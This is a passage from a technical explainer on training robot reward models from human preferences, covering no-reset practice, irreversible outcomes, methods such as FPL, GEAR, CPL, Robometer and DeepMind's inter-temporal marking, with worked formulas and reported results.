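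If laying the table takes as long as clearing it, the robot spends half its time preparing for the next attempt. That may be worthwhile when robot time costs less than human time. But the backward policy has to learn too, and early on it will often fail. After both policies have failed a few times, the plates may be in a corner that the arm can't reach, which neither policy has learned to handle.

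Rewards are harder to design when the environment cannot be reset. In ordinary training, resets return the robot to a familiar set of starting states, and the reward only has to work for what can follow from them. Without resets, Balsells and colleagues point out, it has to work for every situation the system might drift into. Exploration is also harder, because the robot may be unable to get back to a promising state it reached earlier and try something new from there. Balsells and colleagues' system, GEAR, uses occasional human comparisons to help choose intermediate goals that the robot can still reach.

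Even when this kind of practice succeeds, it doesn't replace the other uses of a reset. Attempts that begin wherever the last one ended don't form matched pairs. Balsells and colleagues also test the final policy from a standard set of starting states, so someone must restore the scene for the test, even though the robot never gets a reset to those states during training. A policy may do well from the states that its own backward policy tends to produce but struggle with a table that a person has laid.

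### Spills, breakages and injuries

Some outcomes are irreversible. A robot can pick up a fallen fork, but it can't put spilled wine back in the glass or remove a scratch from the table. If the first attempt in a pair breaks a glass, the second attempt needs a new one, and an heirloom has no exact replacement.

Being unable to reset the environment can bias the comparisons that people collect. Suppose staff abandon a pair whenever the first attempt breaks something, because restoring the scene would take too long. The missing pairs are then the ones with the worst behaviour, and the preference model learns from data in which almost nothing breaks. Recording the breakage as a loss would preserve some of the information, but without a second attempt nobody would know whether the other policy would also have broken something.

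Safety checks, though justified, filter the evidence in a similar way. Atreya and colleagues first ran each new policy on a few tasks with a trained evaluator ready to step in. Only policies that passed went to the other institutions. The later comparisons therefore provide little evidence of how often an unscreened policy would damage its surroundings.

In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, evaluators could stop any attempt at a predefined task if it risked damaging the robot or the objects. A stopped attempt counted as a failure with no progress. On the two-armed robot, evaluators stopped testing one policy after a single attempt to put a cup in a drawer, and another after nine attempts to take a bowl out of a microwave. The researchers had planned 25 attempts for each and scored the missing ones as zero.

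That rule is sensible for ranking policies, but it would make a poor reward because it gives zero both to a robot that never moves and to one that someone stops just before it smashes a glass. Most owners would much prefer the first. A side-by-side comparison could separate the two runs if raters knew why the second one had stopped. If they saw only a clip that ended early, they might even prefer the second robot because it seemed to be moving with purpose.

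Irreversible outcomes also limit practice without resets. If each attempt has a 1% chance of ending in a state that the robot can't undo, the chance of getting through 100 attempts without one is 37%. A person has to step in after each such failure, and some failures end the practice for good. A simulator can be reset after any failure, but shattering glass and spreading liquid are difficult to simulate accurately.

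An injury rules out a matched second attempt. If a robot pinches someone's hand while reaching for a plate, nobody should recreate the situation to find out whether another policy would have been gentler. Even after a near miss, the person will probably sit farther away next time, so the second attempt would not start from the same state.

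## Comparing recorded robot runs that start differently

Researchers can't repeat a run in which a robot broke a glass, but the robot's cameras have usually recorded it, so raters can still compare it with another run. Researchers therefore often don't require paired runs to start the same way. They record runs as they happen, pair the recordings afterwards, and ask raters to judge the two videos side by side. Someone still has to set the table for each run, but not in exactly the same way, and the raters can work at any time and from anywhere.

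A hundred recorded runs make 4,950 possible pairs, so a team that pairs recordings afterwards could pick those whose opening images look alike. This would remove some of the starting advantages that can decide a comparison between unmatched runs, but not those a camera can't show, such as a fuller battery.

### What the two recordings must share

A rater's preference between two videos is hard to interpret unless both robots were trying to do the same task. If one robot is clearing a table and the other is folding napkins, the rater might prefer the first because it worked more skilfully, or only because they would rather have a clear table.

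The recordings should also show roughly the same stage of the task. It is hard to compare a gripper approaching the first plate with a gripper lowering the last glass into the sink, and a model fitted to such answers may learn to rate late stages highly. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, avoid this problem by showing raters complete runs, but raters then have to watch for longer and their answers are less specific.

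A recording's length can also distort the comparison. A robot that fails may keep trying until its time runs out, and a preference model could then learn to judge a run by its duration. In *ROBOMETER*, a paper on a general-purpose reward model for robots, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore reduce both recordings in a pair to eight frames.

### One answer for each criterion

Even two complete runs of the same task can leave a rater without a good answer. In one task that Torne and colleagues set at Stanford, a robot moves toast from a tray to a plate. In one run it might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use a spatula but drop the toast. Which run is better overall depends on what the rater cares about.

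Their method, Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), asks for a separate answer on each criterion, such as hygiene, speed or quality of plating. Raters can name the criteria themselves in ordinary words. The preference model receives the criterion's name along with the video, and the loss has one Bradley-Terry term for each criterion:

```
loss for one pair = - sum over criteria k of
    ln σ( r(run preferred on k, k) - r(other run, k) )
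```

Suppose the model gives the gripper run −0.5 for hygiene and 1.0 for plating, and gives the spatula run 1.0 and −0.8. If a rater prefers the spatula run for hygiene and the gripper run for plating, both answers match the model's scores, which differ by 1.5 and 1.8, and together they add 0.35 to the loss. A single overall score can't represent both preferences. If half the raters put hygiene first and half put plating first, the loss is lowest when both runs get the same score, and each answer then adds 0.69.

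The preference model starts from an existing vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, with about 4 billion parameters. Because it reads the criterion as text, answers from a rater who writes "fast" can also improve the scores for "speed". At each sampled moment, the model scores the run so far, so a score can depend on something that happened much earlier, such as whether the gripper touched the toast. The model then adds up these scores.

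PPO would need too many runs on a real robot, so Torne and colleagues used imitation. They fine-tuned an existing vision-language-action model to copy all the recorded runs, good and bad, and added each run's scores to its instruction. A run might have a speed score of 0.5 and a hygiene score of −2.1, measured in standard deviations from the average. At test time, the operator asks for high scores, and the policy behaves as it did in the high-scoring runs. The team can then record runs of the new policy, collect more comparisons and train again.

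### FPL on real robots

The robot arm set a table, plated toast, folded shorts and put a cube into a chosen bowl. Objects started in different positions from run to run. Each method had 20 trials per task, with these success rates:

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
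| Imitation, with successful runs added | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| One overall preference, more pairs | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| FPL | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

FPL's average is 38 percentage points above that of the next best method, which imitates the demonstrations and the successful runs. That method uses no comparisons, yet it did at least as well as learning from overall preferences. On these tasks, ordinary side-by-side labels apparently helped no more than knowing which runs had succeeded.

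The number of labels doesn't explain the difference. For the toast task, raters compared 295 pairs and supplied 1,477 labels, about five per pair. The team also collected 1,492 overall preferences, each on its own pair, and the policy trained on those succeeded in 10% of trials, against 70% for FPL. (For the shorts, matching the number of labels would have cost too much, so the team gave the overall preferences more labelling time than FPL instead.)

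Each FPL label took a little over half as long as an overall preference, because raters watched each pair of videos once and then answered several questions. A pair with five labels therefore takes about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one. The extra time helped a good deal here, but a team with few raters and many short clips might decide it isn't worthwhile.

For the toast task, raters used 41 names for their criteria, which fell into six topics. On the shorts task, they first judged whether each fold happened. Once the robot could fold reliably, they judged wrinkles and alignment instead. An engineer using a fixed reward would have had to rewrite it at that point.

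Naming a criterion doesn't equalise the starts, so a run that began with the toast beside the plate will probably still look faster than one that began with it at the far end of the tray. Torne and colleagues also note that someone has to choose which scores to request at test time. The most reliable evidence for FPL is the large average gain, because with 20 trials the standard error on a single task can exceed 10 points.

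### What the simulated tasks add

In simulation, ordinary comparisons did much better. One task was to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. Another was to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, after training on demonstrations that were fast only for the left-hand peg. The researchers then tested the same policy on the left-hand peg. The table gives the success rate for the boxes and the throughput, or successes per unit of time, for the pegs.

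| Method | Objects in boxes | Right peg | Left peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Imitation, with successful runs added | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Conditioning on success and time left | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Imitation weighted by FPL's reward | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| One overall preference, more pairs | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
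| FPL | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.24 |

The demonstrations for the box task included few complete successes, so a method that learns only from success had little data to learn from. It reached 0.17 at best, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for learning from overall preferences. FPL's 0.84 is not clearly better than 0.79, given standard errors of 0.09 and 0.06 over three training runs.

The method in the row with 0.18 used FPL's learned reward but averaged the criteria and gave high-scoring runs more weight in imitation. It did far worse than FPL, so how the policy uses the reward also matters. Comparisons probably explain only part of FPL's results.

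On the peg task, FPL combined the speed of the left-peg demonstrations with the location of the slow right-peg ones. The policies trained on overall preferences also put the nut on the requested peg about nine times out of ten or better, but they took about 392 to 396 steps on average, compared with about 253 for FPL.

### Asking which state is closer to the goal

Raters can compare states instead of behaviour. In GEAR, a 2023 system from Balsells and colleagues for robot practice without resets, a remote rater looks at two states the robot has visited and says which is closer to the goal. The states can come from different runs or different hours of practice, because the rater judges both against the same goal, regardless of how the robot reached them.

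GEAR fits a distance *d* to these answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. For states *i* and *j* and goal *g*:

```
P(i judged closer than j) = σ( d(j, g) - d(i, g) )
```

The robot uses the distances to choose where to explore. It samples states from its past experience and discards those it probably can't reach from where it is now. A state passes this test if similar pairs of current state and destination are common enough in the robot's recorded practice. From the remaining states, the robot picks an intermediate goal at random, with closer ones more likely. If three candidates have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If no state passes the test, the robot explores at random.

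The policy itself learns by imitating the robot's own past behaviour. If the robot tries to push a bowl to the left edge of the table and the bowl ends up in the middle, GEAR trains on the recording as a correct example of how to push a bowl to the middle. A rater's mistake may send the robot to explore an unhelpful place, but it doesn't make these examples wrong, because each is labelled with where the bowl actually ended up.

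Balsells and colleagues tested this on two real robots with paid raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room with obstacles, using 453 answers from 40 people over eight hours. An arm learned to push a bowl, using 200 answers from 22 people in about an hour. Both robots started with about ten demonstrations and improved without resets during training.

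The comparisons with other methods used four simulated tasks, and a program supplied the answers to keep the test fair. GEAR did better than earlier methods for practice without resets and standard learning from preferences. It also beat an earlier version that ignored whether the robot could reach a goal, and so often chose unreachable goals and left the robot stuck. These results show how well the exploration method works when the answers are reliable. In a separate test, GEAR learned successfully with answers from experts and from ordinary Mechanical Turk workers.

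Asking about distance to a goal suits navigation and pushing. It would be a poor way to teach a robot to handle plates gently, because a plate can end up in the same place whether the robot slams it down or sets it down carefully. GEAR also used estimated object positions instead of raw camera images, and these estimates took considerable tuning.

### How good a substitute is a program?

In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences* (2025), Merk, Geles and colleagues measured how far a programmed rater can differ from a person. They trained drones to fly powerloops, which are continuous vertical loops. Raters compared simulated flights and the policy learned in the simulator, so bad early attempts crashed only simulated drones. Real drones then flew the trained policy without further training.

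The preference model was an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicted a mean reward and a spread for every moment. Adding these up gives every run a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s*. The chance of preferring run 1 is:

```
P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ( (m1 - m2) / sqrt(s1² + s2²) )
```

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1.2 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 0.80. If both standard deviations are 3, it falls to 0.61, so a prediction can be uncertain even when the model rates one run higher than the other. During practice, the method also added random noise to the reward wherever the five networks disagreed, which encouraged the drone to explore there.

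With 1,000 answers from a program that applied a hand-written reward, the drone reached 88.4% of the performance it achieved when trained directly on that reward. An earlier preference method reached 55.2%. The team then repeated the training with 1,000 human answers, and the resulting policy also flew the loop on a real drone.

But the hand-written reward matched human preferences in only 60.7% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The 88.4% figure therefore measures how well the method recovered a reward that people often disagreed with. Merk and colleagues treat this disagreement as a reason to ask people, and it is a strong reason for tasks where style matters. For a task like putting a cube in a bowl, a hand-written reward would presumably match people's preferences much more often.

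### A million runs without new human labels

Robometer, a model by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, learns from over a million recorded runs. These cover 21 types of robot and include videos of people, simulations and failed attempts. Asking people to compare that many recordings would be impractical, so the team wrote rules to make the comparisons.

One rule pairs runs with the same instruction and ranks a successful demonstration above a failure or, if the dataset includes progress scores, the run with the higher score above the other. Another pairs runs with different instructions, picks one of the instructions, and ranks the run that followed it higher. The last rule plays part of a successful recording backwards and ranks the forward version higher. People did some of the judging earlier, when they marked runs as failures or scored their progress, but nobody compared runs for this project.

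The model also learns to estimate progress. In a successful demonstration, a frame halfway through is labeled as half done. Frames in a failed run can't be labeled this way, because the robot may get close to success and then move further from it. The model can still learn from failed runs through comparisons, which only require knowing that a failure is worse than a success.

The team tested this on 976 runs from scenes that were not in the training data. They measured how closely each model's ranking matched the correct order of failed, mediocre and successful runs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A model that learned only progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons that excluded failed runs raised this to 0.54, and including failed runs raised it to 0.64. The best competing method scored 0.50. On another common test, which measures whether scores rise steadily during a successful video,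 all three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.95, so that test would have shown almost none of the improvement.

Robometer's scores also helped real robots learn. On a simple task, an existing policy improved from 20% to 85% success in at most 45 minutes of practice, but reached only 55% when a rival model supplied the reward. The rival model often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with the rival model. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Robometer detected when an attempt had succeeded, but people still put the objects back.

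### What changes without a rater

Rules can supply far more comparisons than people can, but only about the differences the rules cover. They can't rank two successful runs with the same progress score, even if one robot set the plate down and the other dropped it from a height. An FPL rater can add "carefulness" as a criterion as soon as carelessness becomes a problem, while Robometer would need suitable labels and more training. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also point out that Robometer can't measure contact forces and may miss rare failures.

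Playing a video backwards is also an imperfect model of failure. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that a real setback, such as a dropped object, happens forwards in time. Their survey includes a test of 27 automatic judges on 1,117 videos of real robots, with labels showing when the robot completed each part of the task and when it undid that part.

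Robometer's final scores worked well for selecting among finished runs. The top tenth by final score contained about twice the proportion of complete successes found in a random sample. Its scores were much worse for detecting setbacks as they happened. They fell only about 26% of the time when the state of the task got worse, and most of the drops came while the task was advancing. Robometer did detect more than half of the cases in which a robot lost something it had already achieved, which made it one of the better methods for detecting that kind of setback.

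General-purpose AI models had different weaknesses. They were fairly good at noticing dropped objects but hardly noticed when a robot put an object in the wrong place. Such a mistake looks like progress unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction. None of the 27 judges could report that the camera didn't show enough to decide.

These results suggest using automatic judges to sort finished recordings, where a mistake adds only one bad training example. A policy trained by trial and error on the same scores has thousands of chances to find their mistakes. Liang, Lin and colleagues also cite a study on a real robot in which learned rewards scored unsafe behaviour too highly, although people rejected it.

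### GRAPE and pairs with different starts

GRAPE, a 2024 method, automatically ranks a policy's runs and trains the policy on the ranking using preference optimisation, the approach that includes DPO. According to Liang, Lin and colleagues, the ranking combines how likely a run was, whether it succeeded, and a cost that a foundation model derives from key points in the scene.

The objection to training this way is that DPO's *Z* term cancels only if both runs in a pair begin in the same state. The probability of a whole run also includes the chance that the environment responded as it did, but this chance is the same for the new policy and the starting policy, so it drops out. The reward that the formula assigns to a run is then:

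```
reward = β × sum over steps of ln( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) )
       + β × ln Z(first state)
```

The last term is roughly the reward the starting policy could expect from the first state, with extra weight on its best outcomes. It is therefore higher for a nearly clear table than for a full one.

Suppose the terms are 1.5 for an easy start and 0 for a hard one, and training has not yet changed the policy, so the sums over steps are both zero. A loss that leaves out these terms predicts an even chance for each run, but the easy one will win 82% of the time. Training then fits these wins by making the actions in the easy run more likely, even if they were no better than those in the hard run.

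Ranking runs automatically doesn't correct for different starts, because an easier start raises both the chance of success and the score. The team still has to match the starts or choose recordings that start similarly.

### Do raters judge reward or regret?

The leftover term would not matter if raters already allowed for the different starts, but researchers disagree about whether they do. The standard method assumes that people prefer the segment in which the robot collected more reward. Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that people instead judge regret, which is how far the robot fell short of the best it could have done from where it was. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues accept this argument in *Contrastive Preference Learning* and build a training method on it.

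Suppose a robot earns a point for every plate it puts in the sink before guests arrive. Segment A begins with the robot beside a stack of plates, and segment B begins with it on the far side of the room.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Most points available at the start | 10 | 5 |
| Points earned during the segment | 2 | 1 |
| Most points still available at the end | 6 | 4 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

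The robot in segment A could have earned ten points but can now finish with no more than eight, so it has wasted two. The robot in segment B wasted nothing. The two assumptions give opposite predictions:

```
P(A preferred), judging reward = σ( 2 - 1 )  = 0.73
P(A preferred), judging regret = σ( 0 - 2 )  = 0.12
```

The two assumptions agree when both runs start the same way and are complete. The most points available at the start is then the same for both runs, and no points are left to earn at the end, so the run with more reward always has less regret. The choice between the assumptions therefore matters most for the unmatched clips that robots usually provide.

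Regret explains some judgments better than the standard method does. A robot reaching smoothly for its first plate and a robot standing still have both scored no points yet, but most people would prefer the first. The standard method can partly reproduce this preference by learning to give points for reaching. But judging by regret is harder for the rater, who has to know what the best policy could have done. Someone new to robots may not know whether an arm could have moved twice as fast without spilling anything.

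The instructions probably also affect whether raters judge reward or regret. Christiano and colleagues asked raters to pick the clip in which better things happened, which sounds more like a question about reward. A team that wants judgments of regret could ask which robot made better use of its situation. In practice, raters may well consider both reward and regret.

### Contrastive preference learning

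If raters judge regret, a policy can learn from their answers without a separate preference model. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) starts from the advantage of an action, which is how much better or worse it is than the best policy's action in the same state. The advantages in a segment add up to the negative of its regret.

Hejna and colleagues use a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. In this form, the best policy π\* has a simple relation to the advantage *A*\*:

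```
A*(s, a) = α × ln π*(a|s)
```

The constant α sets how much variety is worth. The formula allows the policy's own log-probabilities to replace the advantages in the Bradley-Terry model. If *w* is the preferred segment and *l* is the other one, the loss is:

```
loss = - ln σ( α × sum over w of γ^t × ln π(a|s)
             - α × sum over l of γ^t × ln π(a|s) )
```

The discount γ gives later steps slightly less weight. Suppose α and γ are both 1 and each segment has two actions. The policy gives the actions in the first segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the second 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities within each segment gives 0.20 and 0.02, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the first segment with probability 0.20/0.22, or about 0.91.

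This loss has no *Z*, even when the segments begin in different states. The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, which fixes the level of the advantages separately for each state. Unlike an ordinary preference model, a policy therefore can't add a constant to every score.

With a limited number of comparisons, though, many policies fit the answers equally well, and some give high probability to actions absent from the recordings. Hejna and colleagues therefore first train the policy to imitate the recorded segments. They also multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number below 1. With this change, raising the log-probabilities in both segments by the same amount lowers the loss, so the policy stays closer to the recorded actions.

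Researchers tested CPL in 2023 on six simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task, they collected 2,500 runs from partly trained policies that succeeded about half the time, and compared 64-step segments of those runs. CPL matched earlier methods that used reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter as many parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it beat them on five of the six tasks. It also learned from camera images, which many earlier preference methods for robots had avoided.

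In these tests, an expert policy supplied the answers by calculating regret. The results show that CPL can learn efficiently from raters who judge regret, but they don't show that people judge this way. If people judged reward instead, they would usually choose segment A in the plate example, and CPL would make that segment's wasteful actions more likely.

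## Comparing moments within a single run

Two moments from the same run share the same starting conditions. If the table was nearly clear when the robot began, that head start applies to both moments, so it can't be the reason one is preferred over the other. In 2022, the Interactive Agents Team at DeepMind used this fact to avoid matched pairs, which it considered impractical for robots and long interactions. A rater watches one recording and marks the moments when the agent gets closer to its goal or further from it. Each mark becomes a preference between an earlier moment and a later one.

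### Marking a recording

The recordings came from a simulated house where one player, the setter, gave instructions or asked questions, and another, the solver, responded. Each session lasted five minutes. Some paired two people, and others paired a person with an agent that had learned to imitate human solvers. Sometimes a second person watched the agent, took control when it failed, finished the task and handed control back.

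Raters saw the solver's view and the dialogue, and could move back and forth through the video. They marked a moment as positive when the solver completed an instruction or made progress toward it, and as negative when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, the positive moments might be picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. Picking up something else or knocking objects over would be negative. Raters also marked everything the solver said, and counted a sensible question about which ball the setter meant as progress.

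The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 sessions, about 14 per session. The recordings total roughly 30,000 hours. Sessions had an average of 1.2 raters, so most marks can't be checked against a second rater's.

Raters comparing moments within a single run choose which moments to judge, so they spend their effort where something changes. In a side-by-side comparison, software chooses the clips, and raters have to respond even if little happened in either. The drawback of letting raters choose is that the data don't distinguish an event they overlooked from a stretch in which nothing happened.

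### From marks to pairs

The preference model takes in all the images and dialogue up to a given moment and outputs a number called the utility, *U*. Take an earlier moment *t*1 and a later moment *t*2 from the same session. The loss depends on the marks between them:

```
only positive marks:   loss = - ln σ( U(t2) - U(t1) )
only negative marks:   loss = - ln σ( U(t1) - U(t2) )
no marks:              loss = C × ( U(t2) - U(t1) )²
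marks of both signs:   ignore the pair
```

The top two lines are the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with two moments in place of two outputs. The team calls this inter-temporal Bradley-Terry modelling, after the economists' term for choices between outcomes at different times. The formula in the paper's main text omits the minus sign and swaps the two utilities, but the pseudocode in its appendix matches the version above.

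Suppose the table-clearing robot picks up a glass, drops it on the cloth, then picks it up again and puts it in the sink. The model gives these four moments utilities of 0, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.9.

| Earlier moment | Later moment | Marks between | Predicted chance of the rater's preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0) | Glass in gripper (0.4) | Positive | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Glass in gripper (0.4) | Glass on cloth (−0.1) | Negative | 0.62 | 0.47 |
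| Glass on cloth (−0.1) | Glass in sink (0.9) | Positive | 0.73 | 0.31 |

Training ignores the other three pairs because each has both positive and negative marks between its two moments. This is reasonable, since the marks don't show whether the good outweighed the bad. But one of the ignored pairs is the start and the end, so this recording never directly teaches the model that the robot finished in a better position than it started. The model has to learn that from runs without a mistake in the middle. The rater also didn't indicate that dropping the glass was worse than never picking it up, although the utilities of −0.1 and 0 imply it.

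One mark can produce many pairs. If a run has ten moments and a single positive mark halfway through, 25 of the 45 possible pairs have one moment on each side of the mark, and all 25 repeat the same judgement. In the other 20 pairs, both moments are on the same side, and the squared term keeps their utilities close together.

That term should help with a problem specific to comparisons across time. In a good run, later moments are nearly always better than earlier ones, so a model could do well just by giving higher scores as time passes. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that such scores would pass the common test of whether scores rise during a successful video. Among the automatic judges they tested, which did not include the 2022 model, moment-by-moment scores tracked how far into the run each moment came more closely than they tracked the state of the task. Negative marks are especially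 valuable because they give the model examples of later moments that are worse.

### Teaching the model to listen

The preference model has the same basic architecture as the agent trained by imitation and starts from its weights. While it learns from the marks, it also learns to predict what human solvers do and to tell whether an image and a piece of text belong together. The three objectives count equally, and the team found that adding the last two improved the model.

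The researchers also created artificial mistakes in about a third of the sessions by replacing the setter's instruction with one from another session or swapping in something a different solver had said. If the solver puts a tissue roll in the bathtub but the instruction now asks it to count the chairs, its behaviour is wrong even though the video is unchanged. Without such examples, a model might learn to give a high score for picking up almost anything.

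As a more direct alternative, the team trained a model to predict the marks themselves. At each time step, the model estimates the probability of a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark, and the agent receives a mark drawn at random from those probabilities as its reward. Agents trained this way did better than those trained by imitation alone, but significantly worse than those trained with the inter-temporal model.

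### Rewards as changes in utility

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

```
reward at step t = U(t+1) - U(t)
```

In the glass example, the rewards are 0.4, −0.5 and 1.0. The utilities in between cancel, so the rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial one, which is 0.9.

A head start that raises all of a run's utilities equally changes neither the loss nor the rewards, so it does no harm, unlike in the comparisons between unmatched recordings. The cancellation also discourages one kind of exploit. A robot that repeatedly picks up a glass and puts it back gains nothing overall, provided the utility returns to the same level each time. (It may not, because the model takes in the whole history and not just the present scene.)

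During training, the team discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.96 per step, so the cancellation is not exact. The discounted total in the example is 0.4 − 0.48 + 0.92, or about 0.84. The discount has a much larger effect over long stretches. A reward 17 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 100 steps away counts less than 2% as much.

### Practising with a recorded person

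The agent practised in restored copies of the recorded sessions, which replayed the human setter's part while the agent acted. The team calls this setter-replay. The agent learned from the preference model's rewards while continuing to imitate human solvers.

Raters no longer needed matched pairs, but the agent still needed the simulator to reset the house for every attempt. The marking procedure transfers easily to recordings of real robots, but practice that relies on these resets does not.

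Setter-replay also can't teach the agent to hold a proper exchange, because a recorded setter can't respond. The preference model may reward the agent for asking which ball the setter means, but the agent never gets an answer it can use.

The team first tried to solve this by training artificial setters to imitate human ones, so that the setters could respond to the agent. Agents that practised with these setters did as well as those that practised with recordings, both in live tests and on easier test scenarios. They did significantly worse on scenarios in which people had deliberately challenged the agent. Good artificial setters are hard to build because their instructions have to be coherent, possible to carry out and varied.

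### Results with people

In the live tests, people gave the agent an average of 3.5 instructions over five minutes and then judged whether it had succeeded. The agent trained with the learned reward succeeded 89% of the time. The paper gives this as 92% of the human rate in some places and 93% in others, which implies that human solvers succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. The agent trained by imitation alone succeeded significantly less often and took longer.

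More imitation would probably not have closed the gap. On an automatic test of placing one object next to another, the imitation agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. On 162 difficult scenarios taken from human sessions, the agent trained with the learned reward also beat an imitation agent more than twice its size.

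The same scenarios showed why a programmed reward was not enough. Agents trained on programmed rewards for six scripted tasks did well on those tasks but poorly on requests people had made in their own words.

The learned reward also rose throughout training, including on sessions the agent had not practised. People's judgements of the agent improved too, so the rise was not only due to over-optimisation of the learned reward.

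The team also tested whether the cycle could be repeated, on the single task of building a tower. They collected and marked 55,000 sessions with the imitation agent, trained a preference model on them, and used that model to train a new agent. Then they collected another 66,000 sessions with the new agent, updated the preference model and trained again. Each round produced a better agent, and after the second the agent scored higher than people on a set of tower-building scenarios. If sessions lasted the usual five minutes, the two rounds took about 10,000 hours of people's time, not counting the time spent marking the recordings.

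### What a mark leaves out

The researchers warned that their agents might be short-sighted, because people find it easier to judge what has just happened than its later consequences. Suppose the table-clearing robot needs to move a large pan from the sink to the table to make room for the plates. Raters have often given negative marks for putting things on the table, so the agent may avoid doing it even when it is the only way to finish. The discount of 0.96 also makes the agent give less weight to later rewards, so better marks alone might not fix the problem. Having raters judge longer stretches would help, but the agent would get feedback less often.

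Every mark also counts equally. A dropped fork and a broken heirloom each get one negative mark, though their owner would consider the broken heirloom worse. The size of the fitted gap depends only on how consistently people mark an event, and they might mark a dropped fork as consistently as a broken heirloom. A team that needs to distinguish minor mistakes from serious ones would have to ask raters about severity separately.

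The gains were smaller for answering questions than for moving and handling objects. The lack of real exchanges during practice and the training settings may both have contributed. Reinforcement learning had a fifth as much weight for language as for movement, while imitation had five times as much, so reinforcement learning could change the agent's speech less than its movement. The team did not separate the effects of these two factors.

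### Marking when a robot tries again

Progress labels based on elapsed time, like those that Robometer learns from, are wrong when the demonstrator fumbles. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, ask people to mark only the moment when a correction begins. Their method, ReTVL, assumes that the situation gets worse before this moment and better after it. It uses this assumption to form pairs of moments and fits them with a logistic loss, giving less weight to pairs that involve moments far from the mark. Away from the marks, it still uses elapsed time.

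For each of four tasks on a real robot arm, the researchers trained the model on 30 annotated runs and tested it on 20 others. ReTVL scored the moments before a mistake above the moments around the correction in 74% of comparisons. Robometer did so in only 8.6%, even though its scores rose the most consistently during clean, successful runs.

A comparison in the paper supports using preferences instead of invented numbers. The researchers trained another version to predict progress values with an artificial dip at each correction. That version scored the moments before the mistake higher only 49% of the time. Annotators can reliably say that things got worse, but the size of the dip has to be made up.

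The team then used the scores to weight each part of a larger set of demonstrations when training policies to imitate them. Over 20 trials per task, the resulting policies succeeded 80% of the time on average, compared with 62.5% when the weights came from a model based on elapsed time and 41.25% with equal weights. The team did not train the policies by trial and error against these scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy could exploit them. Qin and colleagues also note that their assumption fails when a correction doesn't work or when someone tries again just to explore.

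### Comparing moments against comparing whole runs

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether comparisons within a run are more useful than comparisons between runs. Its annotations record where a robot stalls, loses progress, or recovers. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the moments after the drop should score lower than both the moment before it and the recovery.

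All the versions in the test learned progress from elapsed time in successful runs. One also learned from preferences between whole runs, and another from comparisons within runs, using the same extra recordings. The researchers then trained policies on four simulated tasks and averaged each policy's success rate over the course of training:

| Training for the reward model | Average success during policy training |
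|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 19.6% |
| Elapsed time and preferences between runs | 19.4% |
| Elapsed time and comparisons within runs | 36.7% |

This is probably because the policy's reward came from changes in progress between successive moments, and a preference between whole runs doesn't show when those changes happened. A robot may make useful progress during a run that fails, or drop a cup during one that succeeds.

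But comparisons within runs were not enough alone. A model that continued training only on them ordered moments most accurately, but its scores varied by only 0.002 on average within a run, compared with 0.51 when it also learned from elapsed time. Differences that small give the policy almost no reward. This model was trained with a penalty for scores in the wrong order or too close together. The 2022 method may be less prone to this collapse because it uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps pushing the preferred moment's score higher.

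Policies trained on real robots for 30 minutes per task, including resets. Average success on three insertion tasks was 60.0%, compared with 37.8% with Robometer and 23.3% with only a reward for success. On three easier tasks, the figures were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%, respectively. The learned progress scores supplemented a reward for completing the task. The 2022 agent had no such reward, so errors in its progress scores could do more to change what it learned to pursue.

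Each new task required only about one minute of marking events in five flawed runs, because the model had already learned from a large collection. The team built that collection by keeping 72,592 of about 100,000 recordings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and people who could not see its answers both annotated them. For one source of 8,146 runs, the two agreed on the main type of event 87.6% of the time. When reviewers examined 1,370 runs with conflicts or missing information, they sided with the human annotation in 1,079 and with GPT-5.6 Sol in 230. People were clearly better at these difficult cases, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right often enough to be a useful check.

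### Preferences hidden in a correction

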